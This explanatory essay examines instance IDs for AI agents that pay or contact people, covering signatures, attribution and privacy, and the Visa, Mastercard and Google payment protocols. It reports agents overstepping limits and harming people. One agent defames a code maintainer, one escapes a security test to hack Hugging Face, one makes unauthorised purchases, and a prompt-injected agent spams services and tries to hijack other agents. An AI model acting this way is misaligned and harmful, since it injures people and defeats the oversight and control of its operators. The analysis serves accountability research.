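# Identifying AI system instances that pay or contact people: limits and privacy risks

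## What is an ID for an AI system instance?

An ID for an AI system instance is a record that identifies one running copy of an AI system, such as one user's personal assistant, together with information that other parties can check before they deal with it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) set out the idea when most people knew AI as a chatbot. It matters more now that many systems work as agents, which buy goods, send messages and make phone calls on someone's behalf with little supervision. A shop that receives an order from an agent may not know which system sent it, which company runs that system, or whom to contact if the order is a mistake.

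An ID for an AI system instance would work like an aircraft's tail number, which identifies one particular Boeing 747 and links to its maintenance and incident history, along with some information that applies to every 747. Chan and colleagues want such IDs only in some settings. They consider them most warranted where an AI system makes financial transactions or contacts people, and they recommend limited experiments. Records of an agent's payments and calls also reveal a good deal about the person it acted for.

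### Instances, identifiers and attributes

In this proposal, an instance corresponds to a user and a history of interaction. For most purposes, it can be treated as one chat session. If a thousand people open a chat with the same product, there is one system with a thousand instances. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare an instance to a running program. The operating system gives each program a process number so that it can monitor or restrict that program alone. An instance doesn't have to correspond to a particular piece of hardware, since one chip may handle requests from many instances at once.

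Instances need their own IDs because copies of the same system come to behave differently, while the maker's documentation is identical for all of them. For example, a user may tell one instance to run a scam, another may follow hidden instructions on a web page and end up working for an attacker (a "prompt injection"), and a third may malfunction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise calls for IDs in groups of agents to be fine enough to distinguish otherwise identical peers, and also sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work.

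The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance. It can be random, or it can encode information such as the instance's start time. Chan and colleagues assume a simple form, `system_identifier:instance_identifier`, in which all instances of a system share the first part and the second part is unique to each instance.

An ID consists of an identifier and its attributes, which are any information tied to that identifier. The ID can contain the attributes or link to them. Attributes may concern behaviour (past incidents), properties (test results, or the system card in which a developer documents a system), context (the standing instructions or memory that the instance works from) or relations to other instances. They also differ in how widely they apply. An incident record might cover one instance, all of a user's instances, or all of a hospital's interactions with one dated version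 of GPT-4.

Software can branch and merge, which aircraft cannot, so the proposal needs rules for what counts as the same instance. Chan and colleagues offer these tentatively, for deployers, the organisations that run AI systems for users:

- A user who reopens a saved session gets the old ID back, because earlier incidents and context still bear on how the instance will behave.
- A user who regenerates an answer and continues from both versions has created two branches. Each gets its own ID, with a link to their common ancestor.
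- A composite made out of several instances gets a new ID with links to its parts, which may go on running separately.
- Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a user's own data, can change how a system behaves, so the result gets a new system identifier that links to the original's. The system identifier should also change when the deployer swaps the underlying model.

A deployer can apply these rules only to what it can see. If a user pastes an old conversation into a new chat, this breaks the link between the new instance and its ancestor. A user can also write a program that combines the outputs of instances run by two deployers, and neither deployer may notice that this creates a composite instance. Deployers could catch such cases by comparing inputs across sessions, but they would have to read more of what people type. Chan and colleagues would limit this to high-stakes uses, if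 it is done at all.

Long-lived assistants are also hard to fit into the definition. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can outlast a chat, a model and a server because its memory and unfinished work are in saved state that moves with it. Under the 2024 rules, such an assistant would get a new system identifier when its deployer upgraded the model, although to its user it would be the same assistant with the same unfinished tasks. Linking the new ID to the old one would solve this problem, and the link seems much more necessary for an agent with someone's payment card on file than it was for a chatbot.

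### Why existing labels do not identify an instance

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes four meanings of the term: the trained model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated. A fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) is the same for every copy, and one agent configuration may run as thousands of processes at once, so neither identifies a single instance. The paper also cites a figure of 45.6% for organisations that run their agents on shared API keys, the strings a program uses to access a service. Agents that share a key look like one caller to the service.

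| Label | What it picks out | Why it does not identify an instance |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | A product or version | Every copy has the same name, and any program can send it |
| API token | A user or device at one service | It does not follow the agent to the next service |
| User account | A customer | All of that customer's instances sit under it |
| Watermark | Content that came from an AI system | It marks the text or image as AI-made, not which instance made it |
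| "I am an AI" notice | The absence of a human speaker | It is true of every AI system |
| Proof of personhood | A unique but anonymous human | It concerns the human, not the software |

Some of these can still help. For instance, a watermark could carry an ID, though users may be able to remove the watermark.

A name does little to identify an AI agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives a story in which a man lets his assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the network has been using a defence contractor's access point. The trail leads to an agent that called itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims. The name does not establish who started that agent, or even that it was a Claude. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al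 Kafi and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that there is currently no deterministic way to tell one agent from thousands of structurally identical ones.

### Signatures, certificates and credentials

To be worth more than a name, an ID needs some cryptography, though none of it is new.

A digital signature depends on two related long numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. According to *Digital Signatures* (2017), from the US standards institute NIST, a signature provides assurance that the claimed signer signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. Anyone who intercepts a signed message can still read it unless the sender also encrypts it.

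A certificate shows whose public key it is. In it, a third party called the certificate authority signs a statement that ties the key to a name, which on the web is usually a domain. Let's Encrypt's *How It Works* describes one large authority's procedure. A site's software asks for a certificate, and the authority sets it a task, such as placing a file at a given address on the site. The authority then checks from several points on the network that the file is there. If it is, the authority issues the certificate, which it can later revoke by publishing a notice. The check establishes control of the domain but not whether the owner is honest.

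A credential extends this from names to statements of any kind. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026), written for the web standards body W3C, uses a university degree as its example. The university issues and signs the credential, the graduate holds it, and an employer verifies it. With selective disclosure, the graduate can show some of the statements and hide the rest, and the employer can still check that nobody has altered the ones shown. For an agent, the issuer might be its deployer or an outside auditor, and the verifier might be a shop.

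### When can a service trust an ID?

Chan and colleagues name four conditions that must hold before a railway company can rely on an ID that an agent presents to its website.

1. The ID is unaltered. An attacker might change it on the way, and the encrypted connections that websites already use deal with this.
2. Its author is who it claims to be. An attacker might write an ID and put a well-known deployer's name on it. The deployer's signature, with a certificate for the deployer's key, exposes the forgery.
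3. It belongs to this instance. An attacker might take a genuine ID and attach it to a different agent.
4. The author is trustworthy.

A signature on the ID does nothing against an attacker who copies the whole thing, because the copy carries the same valid signature. Something has to bind the ID to each request or output. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard that ties signed statements about origin to a particular piece of content. An agent could also sign each request with a private key of its own, but *Binding Agent ID* (2025) objects that a key guarantees neither who is operating the agent nor which code is running. It proves that somebody has the key. (How people steal IDs and act under them is a subject for later.)

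Cryptography cannot make an author trustworthy, and Chan and colleagues set that condition aside. Their 2025 paper describes a discouraging precedent. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checks, and one study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it. Even an honest author's description can be out of date. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without revising the original system card, so an ID that met all four conditions could still have led to an outdated description.

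### From action to instance, and from instance to principal

When an agent does harm, an investigator has to establish which instance acted, and then who its principal is, meaning the person or organisation on whose behalf it acted. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) treats the link from action to instance and the link from instance to principal as separate links that only a legal proceeding needs to join. The separation matters for privacy because the parties that hold one link need not hold the other.

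The service is the natural place to keep a record linking an action to an instance, because it received the ID with the request. Intermediaries may also hold this information. For example, Chan and colleagues propose that a bank carrying out an AI system's payment tell the other party the ID.

The record linking an instance to its principal can be kept in several places. A deployer may keep a database that matches IDs to user accounts. Chan and colleagues (2025) suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the information and release it when needed, much as internet providers identify subscribers in criminal investigations. They stress that tying an agent to a legal identity does not mean publishing that identity. In a Chinese national scheme described by He and colleagues, two agencies each hold part of the link. The Ministry of Public Security can match a reference number to a person,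 and the State Information Center can match that number to agents. A legal authority can find out who is behind an agent only by compelling both agencies to disclose their records. A self-hosted agent runs on hardware that the user owns or rents, so there is no deployer to keep such a record, and the 2024 proposal leaves that case open.

Either link can fail while the other holds. In the Chinese scheme, sub-agents can share their parent's key, so a signed action can be traced only to the whole cluster, not to the sub-agent that acted. The record may also lead to a straw principal, a real person whose verified identity somebody else has borrowed, bought or stolen. Such a person, as He and colleagues concede, is identifiable but not responsible.

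Arbel and colleagues call the link between an AI agent's actions and a human "thin" identity. They also want "thick" identity, which would sort AI systems into lasting actors with stable goals so that the law could sanction the agents themselves. An instance ID can help establish thin identity, but it is not evidence that the system it identifies has stable goals or that penalizing that system would deter anything.

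Governments and standards bodies have not settled on a design for AI system instance IDs. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper published for NIST in February 2026. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session that November on what NIST should do next.

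### A train ticket and a table for two

Suppose Hanna uses a personal assistant that a deployer runs for her. She asks it to get her to Leeds on Friday evening and book dinner for two near the station. The assistant buys a ticket on the railway company's website with her stored card. The restaurant takes bookings only by telephone, so the assistant calls through a telephone service and speaks to whoever answers. Hanna is the principal in both dealings, and one instance carries them out.

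Its ID might contain any of the following, in rough order from least to most revealing:

1. A notice that the buyer or caller is an AI system.
2. The system identifier and a link to the system card, which are the same for all the product's users.
3. The deployer's name and an address for complaints.
4. Certifications, such as an auditor's signed statement that the assistant asks its user before spending more than a set sum.
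5. A signed statement that a verified person stands behind the assistant, without a name.
6. The instance identifier. A random string reveals nothing about Hanna the first time, but anyone who sees it twice can tell that the same assistant has come back. This is linkability.
7. Incidents involving this instance, with times and details that could help an outsider work out who she is.
8. Links to ancestor and descendant instances, which join up errands that Hanna may have kept in separate chats.
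9. The assistant's instructions and memory, which could include her address, her diet and the name of the person she is meeting.
10. Her account number or legal name.

The order at the bottom is debatable, because a name identifies Hanna at once, while the memory might contain things she has told nobody else. With selective disclosure, the railway company and the restaurant do not have to see the same items. A restaurant that only wants a number to call if the table is still empty at eight does not need most of them.

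## Why ask for IDs at payments and human contact, and not everywhere?

Hanna's AI assistant might look up timetables, compare fares, read restaurant reviews and check the weather before it buys her a ticket and phones a restaurant to book a table for Friday evening. The purchase spends Hanna's money and the call takes up a stranger's time, while the other steps do neither. Chan and colleagues propose that services ask for an ID for actions like these two, and mostly not for the rest.

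### The argument for a narrow rule

Payments and contact with people have larger effects than most of an agent's other actions. If an assistant misreads a review, its user might waste an evening. If the assistant can trade stocks or transfer funds, a malfunction can cost its user a lot of money, and if it can talk to people, it may persuade them to do things it can't do itself.

The losses also often fall on people who never chose to deal with the agent. Chan and colleagues rely on this point in their examples without setting it out separately: scam callers take money from strangers, and forum operators clean up after somebody else's broken software. Strangers can't watch the agent, while a user who stands to lose money has a reason to watch it.

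Asking for IDs is also more practical at payments and phone calls. An agent can read pages on millions of websites, but it generally needs a bank, card network or trading platform to move money, and a telephone service to call someone. Those companies could ask for the ID. Governments already make financial institutions check identities for certain transactions, so a duty to ask agents for an ID could be added to existing rules.

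Finally, IDs take work to build and can expose users, and nobody knows much about their wider effects on society. A universal rule would extend these problems to every interaction, even a timetable lookup. The number of interactions would be large. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July 2026 Cloudflare report that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human.

Chan and colleagues recommend a milder approach than this argument might suggest. They want limited experiments, in which a payment service could still serve agents without IDs but limit how many requests it accepts from them in a given time. Elsewhere in the paper, they go further and would let services require IDs for transactions of significant sums. They also suggest that a telephone company might require an ID before giving an agent a line.

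These positions don't fit together very well. A rate limit suits phone calls because a scam usually needs many of them, but it does almost nothing to stop a single £2,000 payment, which is well within any plausible limit. For large payments, the choice is whether to require an ID, and requiring one excludes some agents.

### A broken agent and a set of scam callers

Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that consults search engines, shops and discussion forums to recommend things for its user to watch and buy. The agent starts to malfunction, by chance or because of a prompt injection, and the user doesn't notice. It posts spam on the forums, overloads some services with malformed requests and tries to hijack other agents. Each service has the agent's ID, so it can block the agent and report it to the deployer. After several complaints about the same ID, the deployer investigates and may shut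 the agent down and tell the user.

A service could do part of this without IDs. It could revoke the agent's API token or block the IP address (the network address its requests come from). Either step protects only that service, because the agent can carry on at another, and nobody can easily tell that complaints from different services concern the same agent. A service could also contact the user directly, but a user running many agents in the background may not be paying attention.

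The ID is useful here because it is the same everywhere, which is a problem for a rule that asks for IDs only at payments and human contact. Spam on a forum is arguably contact with people, but a malformed request to a search engine is neither contact nor payment. If only banks and telephone companies asked for IDs, most of the services in this example would have no ID to report. An identifier that lets services share information about a broken agent also lets them share information about a working one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much harm the broken agent would do, and that the deployer might ignore the reports.

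In the other scenario, the user is the culprit. A scammer starts an agent, which creates sub-agents at several deployers and has each of them make scam calls through a telephone service. Every sub-agent's ID names its deployer and links back to the original agent. The telephone company stores the ID in its record of each call. When victims complain, the company alerts the police, who go to the deployers, with a warrant if they need one to see the logs, and follow the links between the IDs to the original agent and its user.

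The police could instead ask internet providers to trace the callers' IP addresses, if the telephone company kept those addresses. Chan and colleagues concede that, on a conservative view, IDs would only save time in this case, not make anything newly possible. Saving time matters while the calls are still going out. The link to a common ancestor probably saves the most time, because it shows that calls from three companies' systems belong to one case.

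But the scammer wants to avoid leaving such a link, and can pick deployers that don't issue IDs or run the agents on a rented server. Chan and colleagues bring in the stricter rule for telephone lines because, without it, IDs would help catch only the scammers who volunteer them.

### When is an ID worth asking for?

A simple test compares the loss that an ID would avoid with the cost of asking for it. A service should ask when

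*p* × *L* × *s* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that the action does harm, *L* is the loss if it does, *s* is the share of that loss that the ID would avoid (by preventing it or by helping to recover the money), and *c* is the cost of asking.

Suppose, for illustration, that one agent payment in a thousand goes wrong, that an ID would avoid 30% of the loss, and that asking for one costs £0.05 in computing, delay and abandoned purchases. For a £5 payment, the ID avoids an expected loss of 0.001 × £5 × 0.3 = £0.0015, or 3% of the cost of asking. For a £2,000 payment, it avoids £0.60, or twelve times the cost. The expected saving equals the cost at a payment of about £167.

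*s* is the least certain of these numbers. Chan and colleagues don't estimate it, and their concession about the scam calls suggests that it could be small. If an ID avoided only 2% of the loss, asking for one wouldn't be worthwhile even at £2,000, because the expected saving would be £0.04.

Small payments can add up to a large sum without being worth checking individually. Four hundred payments of £5 also come to £2,000, but checking them all would cost £20 and avoid £0.60 of expected loss. If a single fault causes all of them, such as an agent stuck in a loop reordering the same phone charger, one check could cover the whole run. This suggests applying the threshold to a running total, which would also catch someone who splits £2,000 into thirteen payments to stay under £167. A card issuer can keep such a total for the whole account, while a shop can count only what the agent spends there.

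Privacy is harder to fit into *c* because the harm comes from linking payments to each other, not from each payment separately. The number of pairs an observer could link grows much faster than the number of payments. Ten payments contain 45 pairs, and a hundred contain 4,950.

The harm to privacy may also come years later, if attackers copy the records, and it falls on the customer, while the shop decides whether each check is worthwhile. A shop that values privacy at a fraction of a penny per payment could approve every check and end up with a record its customers would never have agreed to. It would do better to judge the record as a whole, including how long to keep it and who may combine it with other records.

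### Does a victim need someone to sue?

The test treats help after the event as one benefit among several, but He and colleagues give it much more weight. They argue that when an agent's actions have legal consequences, such as fraud, injury or breach of contract, only attribution gives a victim a legal remedy. They define attribution as a reliable path from a harmful action to a specific person or organisation, open only through due legal process.

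They get there by ruling out the alternatives. Visibility isn't enough, because an investigator can watch every move of an anonymous agent and still have no defendant. Reputation may warn the next customer, but it doesn't repay the last one. Prevention will miss some cases, and in those the victim needs someone to hold responsible. He and colleagues think all three are worth having alongside attribution. (Two of the paper's four authors work for bodies that help to run China's national agent-identity system, so they have an interest in the conclusion.)

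This is hard to dispute for lawsuits, because a court can't collect damages from a person nobody can find. Arbel and colleagues likewise treat "Which AI Did It?" as the first legal question to answer.

Victims can sometimes get redress without attribution. A bank can refund an unauthorised payment in full without anyone identifying the thief, and a website can take down a false accusation, which gives its target some of what a court might have ordered. Attribution is also not sufficient for redress, although He and colleagues mark it as sufficient in their comparison. It may lead only to someone fronting for the real principal. Even the real principal may have no money, or may also be a victim if an attacker hijacked the agent.

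Attribution often doesn't need an instance ID, either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's early agent Operator reportedly spent a customer's money without authorisation. The customer knew whose agent it was. A safeguard had failed, and the same failure might have allowed a much larger purchase.

The thesis of He and colleagues is most convincing when a stranger's agent causes the harm and no bank, insurer or deployer takes responsibility for it.

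### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In one such case, in February 2026, Scott Shambaugh closed a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python that has about 130 million downloads a month. The project requires a human who understands the code to take part in any contribution, and Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes the closure as routine. The agent then looked up his past contributions and personal information, and published a post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom". Some of the post's details were invented.

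Nobody knew whose agent it was. The developer Willison (2026) noticed a string of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its profile at the code-hosting site GitHub, which suggested that it ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. There was little stronger evidence available. As Shambaugh points out, no AI company was running the agent, so no company could shut it down.

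In a follow-up post, Shambaugh reports that the agent's activity record shows it working at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours straight and publishing the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that it was acting autonomously at the time, but the record couldn't show whether its operator had told it beforehand to hit back at people who got in its way. He asked everyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. About a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side.

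The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source projects. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between several AI models.

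Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an AI, so the most useful part of an ID would have been a working address for the operator. Rathbun kept submitting code and blogging for days after the attack, and a complaint that reached the operator on the first day might have stopped it without revealing anyone's name. To sue, Shambaugh would also have needed a link to a verified person. The agent's blog was on GitHub's own hosting service, so GitHub could have asked for both.

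Yet nothing in the 2024 proposal would have made the operator of a self-hosted agent supply an ID, and someone who stayed anonymous even when owning up probably wouldn't have volunteered one. A rate limit wouldn't have mattered, since the harm came from a single post. Only a rule that GitHub accepts no agent without an ID would have changed much, and then only if GitHub could recognise agents that hid what they were. (The agent was "untraceable" to a blogger and his readers. A court order for GitHub's login records might have got further.)

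An ID also wouldn't have shown whether a person ordered the attack. To find that out, Shambaugh wanted the history of the agent's "soul" document, a file that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality and that both the operator and the agent can edit. He has since called for rules on identifying AIs, holding operators liable and tracing who owns an agent, and for platforms to be required to enforce them.

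### Too broad and too narrow

The attack on Shambaugh may not count as "contacting humans". It was a web page about him, which the agent then linked to in the discussion of its rejected code. Chan and colleagues give crowdwork sites, telephone services and online messaging as examples of services for contacting people. Messaging alone covers much of what a personal assistant does, such as confirming a restaurant booking or replying to a landlord, and a rule that covers every message is close to the universal rule they set out to avoid.

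A service could narrow the category by asking for an ID only when an agent approaches a stranger unprompted or approaches many people at once, since these features make scam calls harmful. It can also vary how often it asks. The options described by He and colleagues range from one check per session to a signature on every message. More frequent checks create a more detailed record, which lets an investigator attribute more actions but also lets an observer link more of them together.

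Any rule that applies only to agents also faces the problem of telling agents and people apart. Loosemore (2026) notes in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, that many agents will work inside the customer's own browser or app and may look exactly like the customer. If they do, the rule in practice covers only agents that disclose that they are agents. The alternative is to make everyone prove that they aren't an agent, and Hadfield and colleagues list the resulting friction among the drawbacks of an ID system. Chan and colleagues suggest asking for an ID from anyone who fails a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, but only as a stopgap.

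Asking for IDs only at payments and human contact also misses some serious harms. Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its confinement during a security test, got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in didn't require a payment or a conversation, so an ID check at a bank or telephone company would have been irrelevant, and an agent breaking into a server isn't going to present an ID there. Investigators did eventually trace the break-in to OpenAI.

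Chan and colleagues give payments and human contact as examples of services that directly affect the world, so other services could be added. Hadfield and colleagues say more generally that requirements should get stricter as actions become more consequential. People need an ID to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and agents might similarly need one to open an account, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. A US Senate bill, S. 5051, also goes beyond these two settings. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill would have NIST identify or develop standards for verifying agents' identity and registration, and the Federal Trade Commission write access rules for particular sectors.

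Strict rules at payments could make some agents harder to trace. Hadfield and colleagues warn that tight limits on agents' access to ordinary payment systems could drive them to cryptocurrencies, which have no identity layer and no way to reverse a transaction.

### Limits on the action, and liability

Loosemore recommends checking an agent's credentials if it has any, and limiting the action either way. The limits include a spending cap, a fresh request for the customer's confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the result. They work even when an agent shows no ID or the service can't tell that it is dealing with an agent.

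In the cost test, these limits reduce the loss an ID can avoid. If asking the customer to confirm the earlier £2,000 payment catches nine errors in ten, the probability of harm falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. The benefit of an ID then falls from £0.60 to £0.06, barely more than the £0.05 it costs to ask for one. With a spending cap of £150, an ID isn't worth asking for on these numbers.

This objection is strong for payments where the danger is that the agent makes a mistake, but much weaker where the user is doing the harm. A scammer will confirm every call, and nobody can undo the effect of a convincing one. The case for an ID is therefore stronger for calls to strangers than for ordinary shopping, and among payments it is stronger where the payer may be dishonest.

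Making deployers liable could also achieve much of what IDs are meant to achieve, with less information about users. If a deployer has to pay for the harm its agents cause, the victim only needs to know which deployer to pursue, and a name on the call or order is enough. The deployer can work out internally which instance was responsible. Liability would also give the deployer a reason to build better safeguards, which an ID doesn't do directly.

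Liability is harder to assign when several companies' agents work together. Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules, including California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, assume a single agent with one developer, one deployer and one user. If one company's AI travel agent hires another company's booking agent and the booking goes wrong, each company can blame the other's software. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require traceability before courts have to improvise. On this view, IDs help assign liability because the records show whose agent made the mistake. A self-hosted agent like MJ Rathbun has no deployer to hold liable, so somebody has to find the operator first.

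## What does an ID do when an agent pays?

Card networks and technology companies began publishing ID schemes for shopping agents in 2025. One, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, lets an agent prove to a shop's website that Visa has approved it. The protocol works with Visa Intelligent Commerce, a service that gives agents card details to pay with. Visa describes the service as still in development and deployment. Suppose Hanna has a Visa card, and the railway company and her assistant's deployer both use the protocol.

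### Registering the deployer and the card

Every deployer has to register in Visa's agent registry, but Hanna's instance does not. The registration lets Visa check the deployer's signature when the deployer asks for a customer's card details. A deployer can connect to Visa directly or through an intermediary. When an intermediary signs up a deployer, Visa requires the deployer's legal name, website, city, country and contact email, plus either a tax number or details of its relationship with a merchant's bank. The intermediary then holds the Visa account number and adds a field to each request identifying the deployer it is acting for.

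Hanna then enrols her card. Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that works only for purchases this agent makes on her behalf. Her bank can ask her for a one-time code, and she sets up a passkey, a login key tied to her phone or laptop. The *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* from Cybersource, a payment processor that Visa owns, requires the request to register a passkey to include the customer's email address and IP address, and her browser's language, screen size and time zone.

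### From the timetable to the ticket

The purchase then goes roughly as follows.

1. The assistant opens the timetable page and signs its request. In the example that Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, give for Cloudflare, the signature covers the site's domain and the page's path. It also covers a start and end time, an identifier for the agent's key, and a random number called a nonce. A tag shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.
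2. The railway company, or Cloudflare on its behalf, looks up the public key in Visa's directory. It checks that the signature is valid and in date, that the tag is a permitted one, and that nobody has used the nonce recently. The last check stops an attacker from copying a signed request and sending it again.
3. The assistant can also send a signed object that tells the railway company who Hanna is.
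4. Hanna chooses a £58 ticket and approves it with her passkey. The assistant sends her instruction to Visa in encrypted form.
5. The assistant asks Visa for payment details that are good for this amount at this merchant. Visa checks the agent's signature and compares the request with Hanna's instruction.
6. The assistant enters the payment details in the checkout form and attaches a signed hash of them, which is a short fingerprint computed from the data. The railway company computes the hash again from what arrived in the form. If the two differ, something may have changed the details on the way, such as a malicious script on the page.
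7. The railway company's bank sends a request for the money through Visa to Hanna's bank, which approves or declines it. Visa compares this request with the one in step 5 and notifies the assistant of the outcome.

The signature in step 1 covers the page address but not the price. Visa limits the price by comparing the payment with Hanna's instruction.

None of these data identify an instance in the way Chan and colleagues propose. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, each approved agent gets its own signature key, and "agent" here means the product Visa has vetted. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) lists a "unique session identifier" among the signature's contents, but this appears to be the nonce, which changes every time.

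The card token is narrower, because it belongs to one user of one agent. Together, the key and the token identify Hanna's use of this product. If she has a single long-lived assistant, they effectively identify the instance. If she has three chats open and two of them buy the same ticket, Visa can't tell from the key and token which chat made the mistake, and somebody has to ask the deployer.

### Who sees which data?

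Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, lists the data fields of both Mastercard's and Visa's schemes. For Visa's fields, the table combines the guide with documentation from Visa and Cybersource. A dash means that the published fields don't give that party the data, although the party may get it some other way.

| Data | Deployer | Railway company | Visa | Hanna's bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
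| Full conversation with the assistant | Yes | – | – | – |
| Purchase instruction and spending limit | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Agent's key identifier and signature | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Pages that the assistant opens | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Visa-issued token that identifies Hanna | Yes | If sent | Yes | – |
| Device and location identifiers | Yes | If sent | Yes | – |
| Loyalty numbers | Yes | With consent | – | – |
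| Email address and phone number | Yes | With consent | Yes | Already on file |
| Payment Account Reference | Yes | With consent | Yes | Yes |
| Card token, which marks an agent's payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Merchant and amount | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past purchases on the card | Insights, with consent | Its own sales | Yes | Yes |

The railway company can recognise Hanna behind her assistant from six kinds of data: the identity token, the device and location identifiers, the loyalty number, the email address, the phone number and the Payment Account Reference. The Payment Account Reference is a string that stays with a card account even when the card gets a new token. The company could use it to tell that the person who used to buy tickets by hand is the one whose assistant buys them now.

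In its guide, Mastercard tells merchants to create a customer record with the consumer identifier as its unique key. If the customer already has an account under another identifier, merchants should match the two, for example by email address, and store both. Mastercard's reasons are mostly commercial: loyalty discounts, personalised prices, recommendations, and working out which advertisement led to a sale. The railway company needs only the agent's signature to keep out malicious bots, and it needs an address to deliver the ticket.

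Merchants can also recognise Hanna before she buys anything, as Visa wants them to be able to identify the consumer while the agent is still "discovering or shopping". A timetable lookup is the kind of harmless step that Chan and colleagues wanted to leave without an ID, but here the railway company could learn from it that Hanna is thinking about Leeds on Friday. Visa requires consent for sharing consumer identifiers. How much that protects her depends on whether she decides for each shop or ticks one box when she sets up the assistant.

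Mastercard's guide names tracking across merchants as a risk. Its remedy is that merchants should use the network's identifiers only for their intended purpose, which is a rule that a merchant can break. (What merchants could learn by pooling their records is a subject for later.)

### Google's signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, focuses on what the user has authorised. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes the three signed documents, called mandates, in AP2's first version. An intent mandate records what the user wants, a cart mandate records the details of the purchase, and a payment mandate authorises the transfer. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, has two types, a checkout mandate for the seller and a payment mandate for the companies that handle the money. Each comes in an open form, which sets limits, and a closed form, which covers one finished purchase.

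If Hanna is at her phone, she needs only the closed forms of the two mandates. The railway company signs an offer for a particular ticket and price. The assistant prepares both mandates, and a separate screen shows them to Hanna for approval. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids running this screen with a language model, because the assistant requesting approval might then also control what she sees.

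Now suppose cheap tickets go on sale at three in the morning. Before going to bed, Hanna approves open mandates for a ticket to Leeds on Friday, leaving after five, for at most £60. The mandates contain the assistant's public key, so an agent without the matching private key can't use them. When the tickets go on sale, the assistant fills in the closed mandates and signs them itself. The railway company and the payment companies each check the signatures and the limits that concern them.

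Both closed mandates contain a hash of the railway company's signed offer, so nobody can move Hanna's approval from one ticket to another. The hash also lets the payment companies confirm that the payment belongs to the offer without reading the offer. They might try to guess the contents by hashing every plausible ticket and comparing the results, so AP2 requires a type of signature with a random component, which makes guessing impractical. Visa's scheme is less private in this respect, because Visa receives Hanna's instruction.

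AP2 comes closest to identifying an instance. If a deployer gives every instance its own key, the key in an open mandate identifies the instance. If all its customers' assistants share one key, the key identifies only the product. Whether a mandate identifies the consumer depends on who signs it. Hanna may sign with her own credential, or the deployer may sign to confirm that she agreed. In the second case, the railway company can verify the deployer but has to trust what it says about Hanna.

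AP2 may not be used much yet. For *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own.

### Mastercard's agent tokens

Mastercard's Agent Pay resembles Visa's scheme. A certified agent signs its requests, can send a Mastercard-issued token that identifies the consumer, and pays with an "Agentic Token" in place of the card number. These data identify the agent product and the consumer, and the product's certification should make it possible to trace an operator. Like Visa's, they don't include a lasting identifier for the instance.

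Agents are not allowed to pay with a card the customer has saved at the shop, even after logging in to the customer's account. If Hanna's assistant used the card stored in her railway account, her bank would see an ordinary purchase and apply the wrong fraud checks. The bank can tell from the token that an agent is paying.

Mastercard has added a separate record called Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google and made public in March 2026. It links the consumer's verified identity, the instructions to the agent and the outcome of the purchase, and it supports selective disclosure. Kaushik, technology chief of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, reports that both AP2 and Verifiable Intent have since gone to the Alliance. The two may therefore converge.

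### Know Your Agent

The payment industry calls its checks on agents "Know Your Agent", after the "know your customer" rules that banks follow. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) quotes three questions that Zhuoqun Bian, who heads the business-services arm of the Chinese payments group Ant, used to sum it up: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?"

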